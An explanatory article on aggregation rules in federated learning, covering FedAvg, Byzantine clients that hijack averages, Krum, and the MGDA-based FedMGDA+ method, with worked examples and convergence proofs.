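# FedMGDA and Krum: Aggregating Client Updates in Federated Learning When Some Clients Are Hostile

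## Combining client updates, and why a plain average fails

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model. The owners, called clients, use their own data to compute changes to the model and send back only those changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the useful data, such as typed messages and photographs, is private and often large. Clients can also be institutions. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of hospitals pooling medical research and banks building a joint fraud detector.

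The server uses an aggregation rule, usually a weighted average, to combine the clients' updates into a single change to the model. FedMGDA and its fuller version, FedMGDA+, instead look for a step that lowers the loss of every participating client. Krum and Multi-Krum keep only the updates that lie close to one another, to exclude saboteurs. These aims can conflict, because an update from an honest client with unusual data may look much like one from a saboteur.

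### One round of training

A model is a list of d adjustable numbers, its parameters, written w. Each client i has a loss fᵢ(w), which measures how badly the model does on that client's data. The gradient gᵢ of this loss is the list of its d partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. One round goes like this:

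1. The server picks a set of clients, usually at random, and broadcasts the current parameters w to them.
2. Each chosen client trains on its own data, starting from w, and arrives at parameters wᵢ.
3. The client uploads its client update uᵢ = w − wᵢ.
4. The server applies the aggregation rule F to the n updates it has received, replaces w by w − F(u₁, …, uₙ), and starts the next round.

If a client takes a single gradient step of size η, its update is ηgᵢ. Theoretical work often simplifies this by having clients send the gradient itself and letting the server choose the step size. After several local steps, the update is no longer the gradient of any particular function, but it plays the same role. The term "client update" covers both cases.

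McMahan and colleagues' rule is FedAvg (Federated Averaging), which sets F = Σλᵢuᵢ, where the weight λᵢ is client i's share of all the training examples. They describe it as averaging the clients' models. The two are equivalent because the weights sum to one, which gives w − Σλᵢ(w − wᵢ) = Σλᵢwᵢ.

Clients take several local steps because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on posts from more than 500,000 authors, with 200 clients per round. Reaching 10.5% accuracy took 820 rounds with one gradient per client per round, and 35 rounds with FedAvg.

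*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used much the same round at a far larger scale, training a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links. Anyone with the hardware could join. Each participant took 30 local steps on an assigned slice of public text, then uploaded a heavily compressed difference between the old and new parameters. A scoring system filtered the submissions, and the combined step was a plain average of those it accepted. The data was not private, so this is federated learning only in its mechanics, but the aggregation problem is the same.

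### Clients whose data differ

Real clients hold data from different distributions, so their gradients are not all noisy estimates of one common gradient, as they would be if the training examples were divided among them at random. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, models the data as coming from two draws: first a client i, then an example from that client's own distribution Pᵢ. The data is heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when Pᵢ differs between clients. Honest updates then disagree even if every client computes its gradient exactly.

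Researchers study label skew the most. Clients have the same classes of data but in different proportions. In an example from Jimenez and colleagues, one client's pictures are 80% cats and 20% dogs, while another's are 30% cats and 70% dogs. Few public datasets come already divided among real clients, so experimenters usually split an ordinary dataset themselves, mostly by one of two methods.

McMahan and colleagues used sharding. They sorted the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients. Most clients therefore had images of only two digits. With the same FedAvg settings, a small convolutional network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the shards.

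The Dirichlet recipe lets experimenters vary how much clients differ, rather than test only this single extreme. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew each client's class proportions q from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of proportions, with parameter αp, where p is the overall class mix and α > 0 sets how closely clients resemble it. Every client has the mix p as α grows without limit, and each holds a single class as α shrinks to zero. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% at the skewed end of the range, against 86% for a model trained centrally. Server momentum, which carries part of each past step into the next, kept accuracy above 75%, so much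 of the loss could be recovered without changing the average itself.

Of the 235 papers that Jimenez and colleagues surveyed, 27% used the Dirichlet recipe and 20% used sharding. Neither represents real clients faithfully. McMahan and colleagues also split Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, a natural boundary. At the best setting, FedAvg needed 41 rounds on this split, compared with 192 on a shuffled copy of the same text. They conjectured that a few roles with very many lines made local training unusually productive. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a recent review, recommends using natural client boundaries, where they exist, instead of Dirichlet splits, because real clients differ in several correlated ways. Results on artificial label skew, which make up most of the evidence on FedMGDA and Krum, therefore deserve some caution.

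### Clients that send anything at all

So far we have assumed that every client follows the protocol. The server cannot check this, because it never sees the clients' data and so cannot recompute their updates. McMahan and colleagues knew that deployed systems would receive corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They borrowed the term "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may fail in any way. They assume that the server is reliable and that f of the n clients are Byzantine. A Byzantine client can send any vector, knows the aggregation rule and what all the other clients are sending, and can coordinate with the other Byzantine clients. They deliberately give the attacker this much power, since a rule that survives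 it will survive weaker attackers too. Their assumption about honest clients is much less cautious. They treat the honest clients' vectors as independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, which rules out heterogeneous data.

Their first result disposes of averaging in a few lines. Suppose the server outputs F = Σλᵢuᵢ, where the weights λᵢ are fixed in advance and none is zero. Let client n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector it would like the server to output. It sends

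uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substitute this into the sum. The honest terms cancel, the factor λₙ cancels, and F = U.

The proof holds for any honest vectors, any number of parameters and any number of clients, so a thousand honest clients give no more protection than five. Choosing the weights more cleverly doesn't help either. Setting λₙ to zero would stop the attack, but as Blanchard and colleagues remark, the server would first have to know which client is Byzantine.

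To produce U exactly, client n must know the weighted sum of everyone else's updates. An attacker without that knowledge can still swamp the other updates by sending an enormous vector in a direction of its choice. The attack vector is usually long because of the division by λₙ. With 100 equally weighted clients, the attacker must multiply the change it wants in the result by 100. An obvious defence is to limit the length of updates. Lidin and colleagues did this in their open training run by scaling submissions relative to the median length, so that no single participant could dominate. The lemma no longer applies to such a rule, because a client's effective weight now depends on what it sends. However, a hostile vector of ordinary length still passes, and several hostile clients can each send one.

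### A worked example with six clients

In this example, a model has two parameters, and six clients of equal weight each send a gradient. Clients 1 to 4 hold similar data, so their gradients nearly agree and point roughly along one axis. Client 5 is also honest but holds rare data, and its gradient points along the other axis. Client 6 is hostile.

Suppose the server moves from w to w − ηd. For small η, client i's loss falls by about η times the inner product ⟨gᵢ, d⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If the inner product is negative, the loss rises. The last two columns give the inner product for two choices of d: the average of the five honest gradients, (0.76, 0.2), and the average of all six vectors, about (0.47, 0.17).

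| Client | Vector sent | Fall in loss per unit step, honest mean | Fall in loss per unit step, average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ = (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 2 | g₂ = (1, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | g₃ = (1, −0.2) | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 4 | g₄ = (0.8, 0) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5 (rare data) | g₅ = (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 6 (hostile) | (−1, 0) | – | – |

Averaging works tolerably well here. The hostile vector shortens the step by a little over a third, but every honest client still gains. Small changes to the numbers are enough to reveal two separate problems with averaging.

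### Sacrifice and hijacking

Averaging can help most clients at the expense of one, even when all of them are honest. When only the honest clients take part, the averaged step lowers client 5's loss by 0.20 per unit step, compared with 1 for a step along its own gradient. FedAvg also gives client 5 less weight if its dataset is small. At a weight of 0.05, with the other four honest clients sharing the rest equally, the combined step is about (0.90, 0.05) and client 5's loss falls by only 0.05. If the weights are equal but client 5's gradient is (−0.5, 1), so that it partly opposes the majority, the honest mean becomes (0.66, 0.2). The inner product of that mean with client 5's gradient is −0.13, so the step makes the model worse for client 5 while improving it for the other four. Training to the end may not fix this, because FedAvg tries to minimize a weighted sum of losses, and that sum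 can be at its minimum while one client's loss is still high.

FedMGDA is a response to this problem. In *FedMGDA+*, Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020) observe that the weights of an average must be fixed beforehand, and that with such unbalanced data it is unclear whether any particular choice matches what people want from the model. They treat each client's loss as a separate objective and, in each round, choose the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning*, classify the method under "clients as objectives". A later framework by Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, calls a direction non-conflicting when its inner product with every gradient is at least zero, which is the test that the tilted client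 5 fails. The 2020 paper names robustness against malicious clients as a second motive, and FedMGDA+ has features meant to provide it, but the central construction is aimed at fairness.

A hostile client can also hijack the average, using the construction in the lemma. Suppose client 6 wants the server to reverse the honest step, so that U = (−0.76, −0.2). Its weight is 1/6 and the honest gradients sum to (3.8, 1), so it sends 6U − (3.8, 1) = (−8.36, −2.2). The average of the six vectors is then (−0.76, −0.2), and the loss of every honest client rises by as much as it should have fallen. A limit on length would catch client 6's vector, which is more than eight times as long as any honest one. But scaling to the median length would not change the vector (−1, 0) in the table, because its length is 1, the median of the six.

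Krum is designed to prevent a hostile client from hijacking the combined update. Instead of taking a linear combination of the updates, it outputs the one submitted vector whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it. This is sound if honest updates cluster, which they do under Blanchard and colleagues' assumption about honest clients.

Client 5 is the difficult case because it is honest but has rare data. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the NeurIPS version of their paper, list the causes of Byzantine failure as software bugs, network delays, attackers and also "biases in local datasets". On that reading, a client with rare data is one more fault for the server to tolerate. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues consider the same client the one most in need of protection. The server receives six unlabelled vectors. Four lie close together and two lie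 well away, at distances of about 1.4 and 2 from g₁, and the server cannot tell from the vectors alone that the nearer of the two is honest.

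## How the common descent direction is computed

FedMGDA looks for a step that lowers every client's loss, so it must evaluate a model by n losses, one per client, instead of a single loss. Suppose for now that every client is honest and sends its exact gradient gᵢ.

### Comparing models when there are several losses

With a single loss, the model with the lower value is better, but with n losses, one model may suit client 1 and another client 2, and the losses alone do not determine which is better. In multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that handles such problems, one model dominates another if it gives no client a higher loss and at least one client a lower one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, so any other model that lowers one client's loss raises another's. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model lowers every client's loss.

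The server can't test either property directly, since that would mean comparing the model with every other possible model, but it can test a local condition called Pareto stationarity. A model is Pareto stationary if there are nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to one and make Σλᵢgᵢ = 0. At such a model, no direction v has a positive inner product with every gradient, because the weighted sum of those inner products is ⟨Σλᵢgᵢ, v⟩ = 0.

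Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but the converse requires an assumption about the losses. Suppose they are all convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and Σλᵢgᵢ = 0 at some model w\*. Then w\* minimises the convex function Σλᵢfᵢ. A model that lowered every client's loss would also lower this sum, which is impossible, so w\* is weakly Pareto optimal. If the losses are strictly convex, w\* is Pareto optimal, as Hu, Ho and Yu note. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theory guarantees only stationarity for them, just as ordinary gradient descent guarantees only a point where the gradient is zero.

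Even with convex losses, a weakly Pareto optimal point can be far from Pareto optimal. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) gives an example with two parameters and the losses x₁² and x₂², where only the origin is Pareto optimal. At the point (0, 5), the first gradient is zero, so putting all the weight on it satisfies the definition of Pareto stationarity, even though the second loss could fall from 25 to 0 without raising the first.

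Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues argue that these notions enforce fairness by themselves, since they rule out improving one client at another's expense. This holds for each step FedMGDA takes from the current model, but not necessarily for the final model. A model that minimizes client 1's loss is Pareto stationary however badly it serves the other clients.

### From the worst-off client to the shortest vector

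Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues begin their derivation with an older method, agnostic federated learning, which minimises the largest client loss. A client can take over that method by adding a constant to its reported loss. They therefore measure each loss relative to its value at the current model wₜ, and look for the model w that minimises the largest change:

minimise over w: maxᵢ [fᵢ(w) − fᵢ(wₜ)].

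An added constant now cancels. The problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so they replace each change with an upper bound. Write the new model as w = wₜ − ηv, where v is the direction and η the step size. Suppose each loss is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then, for η no larger than 1/L,

fᵢ(wₜ − ηv) − fᵢ(wₜ) ≤ −η⟨gᵢ, v⟩ + (η/2)‖v‖².

The first term on the right is the change that the gradient predicts. The second is a quadratic penalty that allows for curvature and discourages long steps. Dividing by η leaves the problem that the server actually solves:

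minimise over v: maxᵢ {−⟨gᵢ, v⟩} + ½‖v‖².

The server chooses the step that maximizes the smallest gain among the clients, minus a penalty for the step's length.

This is a search over all the parameters of the model, possibly millions of them. Its dual is a search over n client weights. The largest of n numbers is also the largest weighted average of them, so the problem becomes

minimise over v, maximise over λ: −⟨Σλᵢgᵢ, v⟩ + ½‖v‖².

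The expression is convex in v and linear in λ, and under those conditions swapping the minimum and the maximum does not change the answer. Now hold λ fixed and minimise over v. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = Σλᵢgᵢ, and the expression takes the value −½‖Σλᵢgᵢ‖². To maximise that over λ, the server makes the weighted average as short as it can:

λ\* = the weights that minimise ‖Σλᵢgᵢ‖², and v = Σλᵢ\*gᵢ.

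The set of all weighted averages of the gradients is their convex hull. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the tips of the gradient arrows. The direction v is the point of the hull nearest to the origin. If the hull contains the origin, v is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, and training stops.

This is the multiple gradient descent algorithm, MGDA. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues credit it to Hiroaki Mukai (1980), Jörg Fliege and Benar Fux Svaiter (2000), and Jean-Antoine Désidéri (2012), who each arrived at it separately. Fliege and Svaiter posed it as the problem of the worst-off objective, while Désidéri, who gave it its present name, posed it as the problem of the shortest vector. Quinton and Rey write out the proof that each problem is the dual of the other. Recent work such as *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant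 Update* (2026) still starts from the same pair of problems.

### Why no participating client loses

The shortest vector in the hull has a non-negative inner product with every gradient, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take any client i and any number t between 0 and 1. The point v + t(gᵢ − v) lies on the line from v to gᵢ, so it is in the hull, and it cannot be shorter than v:

‖v‖² ≤ ‖v + t(gᵢ − v)‖² = ‖v‖² + 2t⟨v, gᵢ − v⟩ + t²‖gᵢ − v‖².

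Subtract ‖v‖² from both sides, divide by t, and let t shrink to zero. What remains is ⟨v, gᵢ − v⟩ ≥ 0, or

⟨gᵢ, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖².

This inequality is stronger than the claim. Unless v is zero, every client's loss falls by at least η‖v‖² to first order. For finite steps with η at most 1/L, combining the inequality with the smoothness bound guarantees that each loss falls by at least (η/2)‖v‖².

The same inequality also implies that all clients with positive weight gain equally, and that clients with zero weight gain at least as much. The weighted average of the inner products, Σλᵢ\*⟨gᵢ, v⟩, equals ⟨v, v⟩ = ‖v‖². Since no inner product is below ‖v‖², every one with positive weight must equal ‖v‖².

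### The five honest clients

In the earlier example with five honest gradients, the side of their hull facing the origin runs from g₄ = (0.8, 0) to g₅ = (0, 1), so the point nearest the origin is a mixture of those two. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) uses a formula for the two-gradient case as a building block. The weight on g₄ is ⟨g₅ − g₄, g₅⟩ / ‖g₄ − g₅‖², clipped to the range [0, 1]. Here it is 1/1.64, or about 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for g₅ and gives the direction v ≈ (0.49, 0.39).

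| Client | MGDA weight | Fall in loss per unit step, honest mean | Fall in loss per unit step, MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5 (rare data) | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

All five inner products are positive, and the smallest, 0.39, equals ‖v‖², as the proof requires. Clients 1, 2 and 3 have zero weight, yet each gains more than clients 4 and 5, whose gradients make up the whole step. A weight of zero in MGDA therefore means that a step chosen for the other clients already serves that client well enough, not that the server has ignored its interests.

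Client 5 gains almost twice as much as it did from the mean, and the other four gain less. The average fall across the five clients is 0.45, down from 0.62. Much of that difference comes from a shorter step, since v has length 0.62 and the mean has length 0.79. If the server scaled both directions to the same length, the average fall would be only about 9% lower under MGDA.

In this version the mean was already a common descent direction, though it lowered some clients' losses more than others'. In the tilted version, client 5 sends (−0.5, 1) and the mean raises its loss. MGDA then puts weights of about 0.53 on client 3 and 0.47 on client 5. The resulting direction is about (0.29, 0.37), and every client's loss falls by at least 0.22 per unit step. The weight that client 4 had before now goes to client 3, whose gradient now conflicts most with client 5's.

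### Solving for the weights

In two dimensions one can find the nearest point from a drawing. A server with 100 clients and a million parameters has to solve for it numerically, and the size of the model turns out to matter little. Expanding the squared length gives

‖Σλᵢgᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = λᵀGλ,

where G is the n × n matrix of inner products between the clients' gradients. Minimising λᵀGλ over non-negative weights that sum to one is a convex quadratic program, a standard type of problem. Once the server has G, it does not need the gradients again until it forms the final weighted average.

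Computing G takes the most computation. The matrix is symmetric, so 100 clients require 5,050 inner products. With a million parameters, that is about five billion multiplications, which a server can handle easily. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters and to the square of the number of clients. When Sener and Koltun applied MGDA to single networks trained on several tasks, one machine had to compute a separate gradient for each task, which multiplied the training time by the number of tasks. Federated learning doesn't have this problem, because each client computes its own gradient anyway.

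Sener and Koltun also point out that the classical algorithms for finding the nearest point of a hull are a poor fit. Those algorithms expect very many points in two or three dimensions, whereas here there are few points in millions of dimensions. They use the Frank–Wolfe method instead, which works like this:

1. Start with equal weights, λᵢ = 1/n, and compute G.
2. Compute the vector Gλ. Its rth entry is ⟨gᵣ, v⟩, the gain that the current direction v gives client r. Pick the client with the smallest entry.
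3. Find the number γ between 0 and 1 for which (1 − γ)v + γgᵣ is shortest. This is the two-gradient problem again, so the formula above solves it.
4. Multiply all the weights by 1 − γ and add γ to client r's weight. Go back to step 2, and stop when γ is close to zero or after a set number of passes.

On the five honest clients, the method starts from the plain mean, which gives client 5 the smallest gain. The best γ is 0.34, which raises client 5's weight from 0.20 to 0.47. Client 4 now gains least, so the second pass moves weight to it with γ = 0.24. The squared length of v falls from 0.62 to 0.47 after the first pass and to 0.46 after the second, and further passes bring it toward 0.39. The weights of clients 1 to 3 shrink with every pass but never reach zero.

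Stopping early does little harm. Step 2 gives every client's gain, and if none is negative, the current direction is already a common descent direction, though not yet the one that helps the worst-off client most. In experiments with 2 to 40 tasks, Sener and Koltun found that a modest number of passes was enough and that the solver had a negligible effect on training time.

### Why the steps lead to a stationary model

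A step that harms no client is of limited use if training stalls far from any stationary model. For years, each method of combining gradients had its own convergence proof and assumptions. In 2026, Hu, Ho and Yu replaced many of these with one theorem that covers MGDA and several relatives. They measure how far a model w is from being Pareto stationary by γ(w), the length of the shortest vector in the convex hull of its gradients. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the solver.) The theorem requires that in each round the direction v lie in this convex hull and have a non-negative inner product with each gradient.

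The proof uses the plain sum of the losses, F = Σfᵢ, as a yardstick, although the algorithm never sets out to minimise it. Let v = Σλᵢgᵢ. Since no inner product is negative and no weight exceeds one,

⟨v, ∇F⟩ = Σ⟨v, gᵢ⟩ ≥ Σλᵢ⟨v, gᵢ⟩ = ‖v‖².

So the step always makes progress on F. If F is smooth with constant M, a step of size 1/M lowers it by at least ‖v‖²/2M. The losses are non-negative, so F cannot fall by more than its starting value F(w₀), and over T rounds the squared lengths ‖v‖² can add up to no more than 2M·F(w₀). At least one round must then have ‖v‖² ≤ 2M·F(w₀)/T. Because v is in the hull, γ can't be larger than ‖v‖, and therefore

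the smallest γ(wₜ) over T rounds ≤ √(2M·F(w₀)/T).

This is a rate of O(1/√t), so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. No general method of this kind does better on non-convex losses, even when there is only one loss. With convex losses and steps that never raise any loss, Hu, Ho and Yu obtain the faster rate O(1/t) for a weighted average of the losses, extending a result that Fliege, Vaz and Vicente proved for MGDA in 2019. Since the conditions apply to each round separately, a server could switch between rules that meet them from round to round and keep the O(1/√t) guarantee.

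The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Averaging violates the second whenever it raises a client's loss, yet it still reaches Pareto stationarity at the same rate because it is gradient descent on a single function. Convergence is therefore a weak reason to prefer FedMGDA to FedAvg. The stronger reason is that FedMGDA is designed to avoid raising any participant's loss in any round. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues also argue that with non-convex losses, MGDA can reach Pareto stationary models that FedAvg may miss whatever weights it uses.

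The theorem also assumes exact gradients, but clients usually estimate theirs from small batches of data. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) explains that this matters more for MGDA than for averaging because the server uses the same noisy gradients to choose the weights and to take the step, which biases the result. For example, a model might have one parameter and two clients whose true gradients are both 1, but who each independently report 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The mean of their reports is 1 on average, but MGDA picks the smaller report, which is 0.5 three times out of four, so its step averages 0.75. The paper cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge when gradients are noisy.

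### How the length of a gradient matters

Hu, Ho and Yu also derive the rules from a single optimisation problem. They define client i's gain as ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ and choose v to maximise some summary of the gains minus ½‖v‖². If the summary is the average gain, the solution is the plain mean of the gradients. If it is the smallest gain, the solution is the MGDA direction. Averaging therefore depends on the total gain, to which clients with long gradients contribute most, while MGDA considers only the client with the smallest gain.

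Often that is the client with the shortest gradient. Each gradient is a point of the hull, so the shortest vector in the hull is never longer than the shortest gradient. Suppose client 5 in the untilted example has nearly finished learning and sends (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 1). MGDA now gives it 97% of the weight, and the direction shrinks to about (0.03, 0.09). Client 1's gain per unit step falls from 0.49 to 0.03, while under the plain mean it stays at 0.76. If client 5's gradient reaches zero, training stops for everyone, as at the point (0, 5) in Quinton and Rey's example. If client 5 instead sends a long gradient, such as (0, 100), MGDA gives it almost no weight, whereas it would dominate the mean.

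Quinton and Rey designed UPGrad (unconflicting projection of gradients) to avoid conflict without this sensitivity. UPGrad replaces each gradient with the nearest vector in what they call the dual cone, the set of all directions that have a non-negative inner product with every gradient. It then averages the replacements. The average also lies in the dual cone, so it doesn't conflict with any gradient. If no two gradients conflict, UPGrad gives their plain mean. The server can again work from the matrix G, but it has to solve n quadratic programs instead of one.

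The tilted example separates the three rules clearly. The entries are again falls in loss per unit step:

| Client | Mean | MGDA | UPGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 5 (rare data, tilted) | −0.13 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

UPGrad turns client 5's loss into a gain and reduces the other four clients' gains very little. MGDA gives client 5 a larger gain but cuts everyone else's by roughly half or more. UPGrad also has a property Quinton and Rey call linear under scaling, which means that if a client's gradient becomes ten times shorter, its contribution to the step becomes ten times smaller and the other contributions don't change. In the untilted example, client 1 still gains 0.76 under UPGrad when client 5 sends (0, 0.1).

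In their experiments, Quinton and Rey treated each training image as a separate objective. They trained small networks on 1,024 images at a time from six datasets and tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 47.7% with the mean, 48.1% with UPGrad and 32.9% with MGDA. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 69.6%, 69.7% and 41.7%. They attribute MGDA's low accuracy to its sensitivity to small gradients. This setting is hard for MGDA because a network soon fits some individual images almost perfectly, and their gradients nearly vanish. That is less likely to happen with a client's whole dataset, but clients do finish learning at different times, and a hostile client can send a short vector on purpose. FedMGDA+ removes differences in length by scaling every update to length one before it computes the weights.

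## What FedMGDA+ adds for federated training

Besides scaling updates to length one, FedMGDA+ lets clients train locally, samples a few of them each round, and can limit how far the weights move from preset values. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning Meets Multi-Objective Optimization*, the revised form of the paper that introduced the method, give the whole algorithm. One round goes like this:

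1. The server picks a fraction p of the n clients and sends them the current model w.
2. Each chosen client makes k passes through its data in r batches, with one gradient step per batch. It returns its update uᵢ = w − wᵢ.
3. The server divides each update by its length, ūᵢ = uᵢ/‖uᵢ‖.
4. The server finds the weights that minimise ‖Σλᵢūᵢ‖². They must be non-negative and sum to one, and none may differ from its preset value by more than ε.
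5. The server forms v = Σλᵢūᵢ, chooses a step size η, and replaces w by w − ηv.

When ε = 0, the weights stay at their preset values, and the server takes a fixed average of the scaled updates. Hu and colleagues say this setting recovers FedAvg, but the match is exact only if the server skips step 3. When ε = 1, the weights are unrestricted and the server runs MGDA on the scaled updates. With ten clients and equal preset weights of 0.1, ε = 0.05 keeps every weight between 0.05 and 0.15, while any ε of 0.9 or more leaves them unrestricted.

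### Scaling every update to length one

Scaling the updates keeps the guarantee that no participant is made worse off. With unrestricted weights, the shortest vector v still satisfies ⟨ūᵢ, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖². Since uᵢ is a positive multiple of ūᵢ, its inner product with v is also positive.

In the untilted example with five honest clients, the scaled rule puts half the weight on client 3 and half on client 5, which gives a direction of about (0.49, 0.40). Client 1's loss falls by 0.49 per unit step, as it did under plain MGDA. When client 5 has nearly finished learning and sends (0, 0.1), plain MGDA cuts client 1's gain to 0.03, but the scaled rule gives the same direction and client 1 still gains 0.49. The direction is also the same if client 5 sends (0, 100).

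Scaling the gradients discards the information in their lengths. A client close to its minimum has a short gradient that is often mostly noise, and scaling gives that noise as much influence as a strong signal from another client. Scaling also keeps the combined step from shrinking as the clients' gradients shrink, so the server has to reduce η. Hu and colleagues multiplied η by a constant factor every 100 rounds.

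The experiments also included a constant η. On CIFAR-10, with 20 of 100 clients each taking one step on all their data per round, accuracy ended at 6.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Reducing η to a tenth of its starting value over training raised accuracy to 70.1%. Scaling alone doesn't explain the collapse, because a plain average of the scaled updates reached 66.1% with the same constant η.

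An update of exactly zero has no direction, so step 3 fails for it. The algorithm has no rule for this case.

### Limiting the weights

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for ε. First, a fixed average may achieve better average performance than MGDA, and ε lets the server choose a compromise between the two. Second, ε caps each client's weight. With equal preset weights and s participants, no client's weight can exceed 1/s + ε, so no client can contribute a vector longer than that to the combined step.

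In exchange, the server gives up the guarantee that no participant is harmed. The proof of that guarantee moves v a little way toward any one client's gradient and uses the fact that the result is still an allowed combination. Once the weights have limits, it may not be. The tilted example, where client 5 sends (−0.5, 1), shows the effect. The entries are falls in loss per unit step:

| Client | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 |
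|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 5 (rare data, tilted) | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Weight on client 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.1, the cap keeps client 5's weight too low to stop its loss from rising. The server cannot determine in advance which ε is large enough, because that depends on how sharply the gradients conflict in each round.

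To test the compromise, Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε set to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The average training loss was lowest at ε = 0, as expected, since that setting minimises it directly. But when the clients' data differed, some values between 0 and 1 gave higher average test accuracy than ε = 0.

### Local training and sampling

Local training saves communication, as in FedAvg, but it weakens the guarantee that no client's loss rises. After several local steps, a client's update can differ from its gradient, so a direction aligned with every update can still increase some client's loss.

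With thousands of phones, the server has to sample clients each round, so the guarantee covers only the clients that take part, and the step can raise the loss of any other client. Hu and colleagues regard the guarantee as an incentive to participate, since a client's loss is guaranteed to fall only in the rounds it joins.

They also argue that sampling clients avoids a problem in which MGDA reaches Pareto stationarity in a single iteration and stops, which they say happens whenever more clients take part than the model has parameters. This claim is too strong. Having more gradients than parameters means that some weighted sum of them is zero, but the weights may have to be negative, and Pareto stationarity requires non-negative ones. The five honest clients, for example, share a model with only two parameters, and MGDA still finds a direction that helps all five. It is true, however, that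 adding a client can only enlarge the convex hull, so it can shorten v but never lengthen it. Smaller samples therefore tend to give the server a longer v.

The extra work for the server is small. In their experiments, FedMGDA took almost the same total time as FedAvg.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Hu and colleagues prove three theorems about convergence to Pareto stationary models. All three assume that every client is honest and that no gradient is longer than some constant M. The proofs use unscaled updates, but Hu and colleagues remark that the results carry over to scaled ones if the lengths before scaling stay above some positive constant.

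Their first theorem allows sampling and noisy gradients but only one local step per round. Let vₜ be the direction the server would compute in round t from the exact gradients of all n clients, and v̂ₜ the direction it actually computes. Write σₜ² for the expected value of ‖vₜ − v̂ₜ‖². If the losses are L-smooth and the step size ηₜ is at most 1/(2L), then for any client i,

the smallest E‖vₜ‖² over T rounds ≤ 2[fᵢ(w₀) − E fᵢ(w_T) + Σηₜ(Mσₜ + Lηₜσₜ²)] / Σηₜ.

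Here E is an average over the random draws. The right-hand side goes to zero if at least one client's loss is bounded below, Σηₜ is infinite, and Σσₜηₜ is finite.

An infinite Σηₜ is a standard requirement, since otherwise the steps might shrink too fast for the model to make enough progress. Requiring Σσₜηₜ to be finite as well is much more demanding. If σₜ settles at any positive constant, Σσₜηₜ is also infinite, however quickly the steps shrink, so the direction itself has to become accurate as training goes on.

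Ordinary stochastic gradient descent doesn't need this because its errors average to zero. Their first-order effects cancel, leaving a term proportional to ηₜ²σₜ², which small steps keep under control. MGDA's errors don't average to zero, as the earlier example of two clients with noisy reports showed, so the term ηₜMσₜ stays in the bound.

The basic remedy is to increase the batch size every round, an approach that *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) attributes to Liu and Vicente. For σₜ to fall like 1/t, for example, the batches would have to grow like t², because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A client with 400 images would soon be using its whole dataset, which removes the noise from batches but not the variation from sampling clients.

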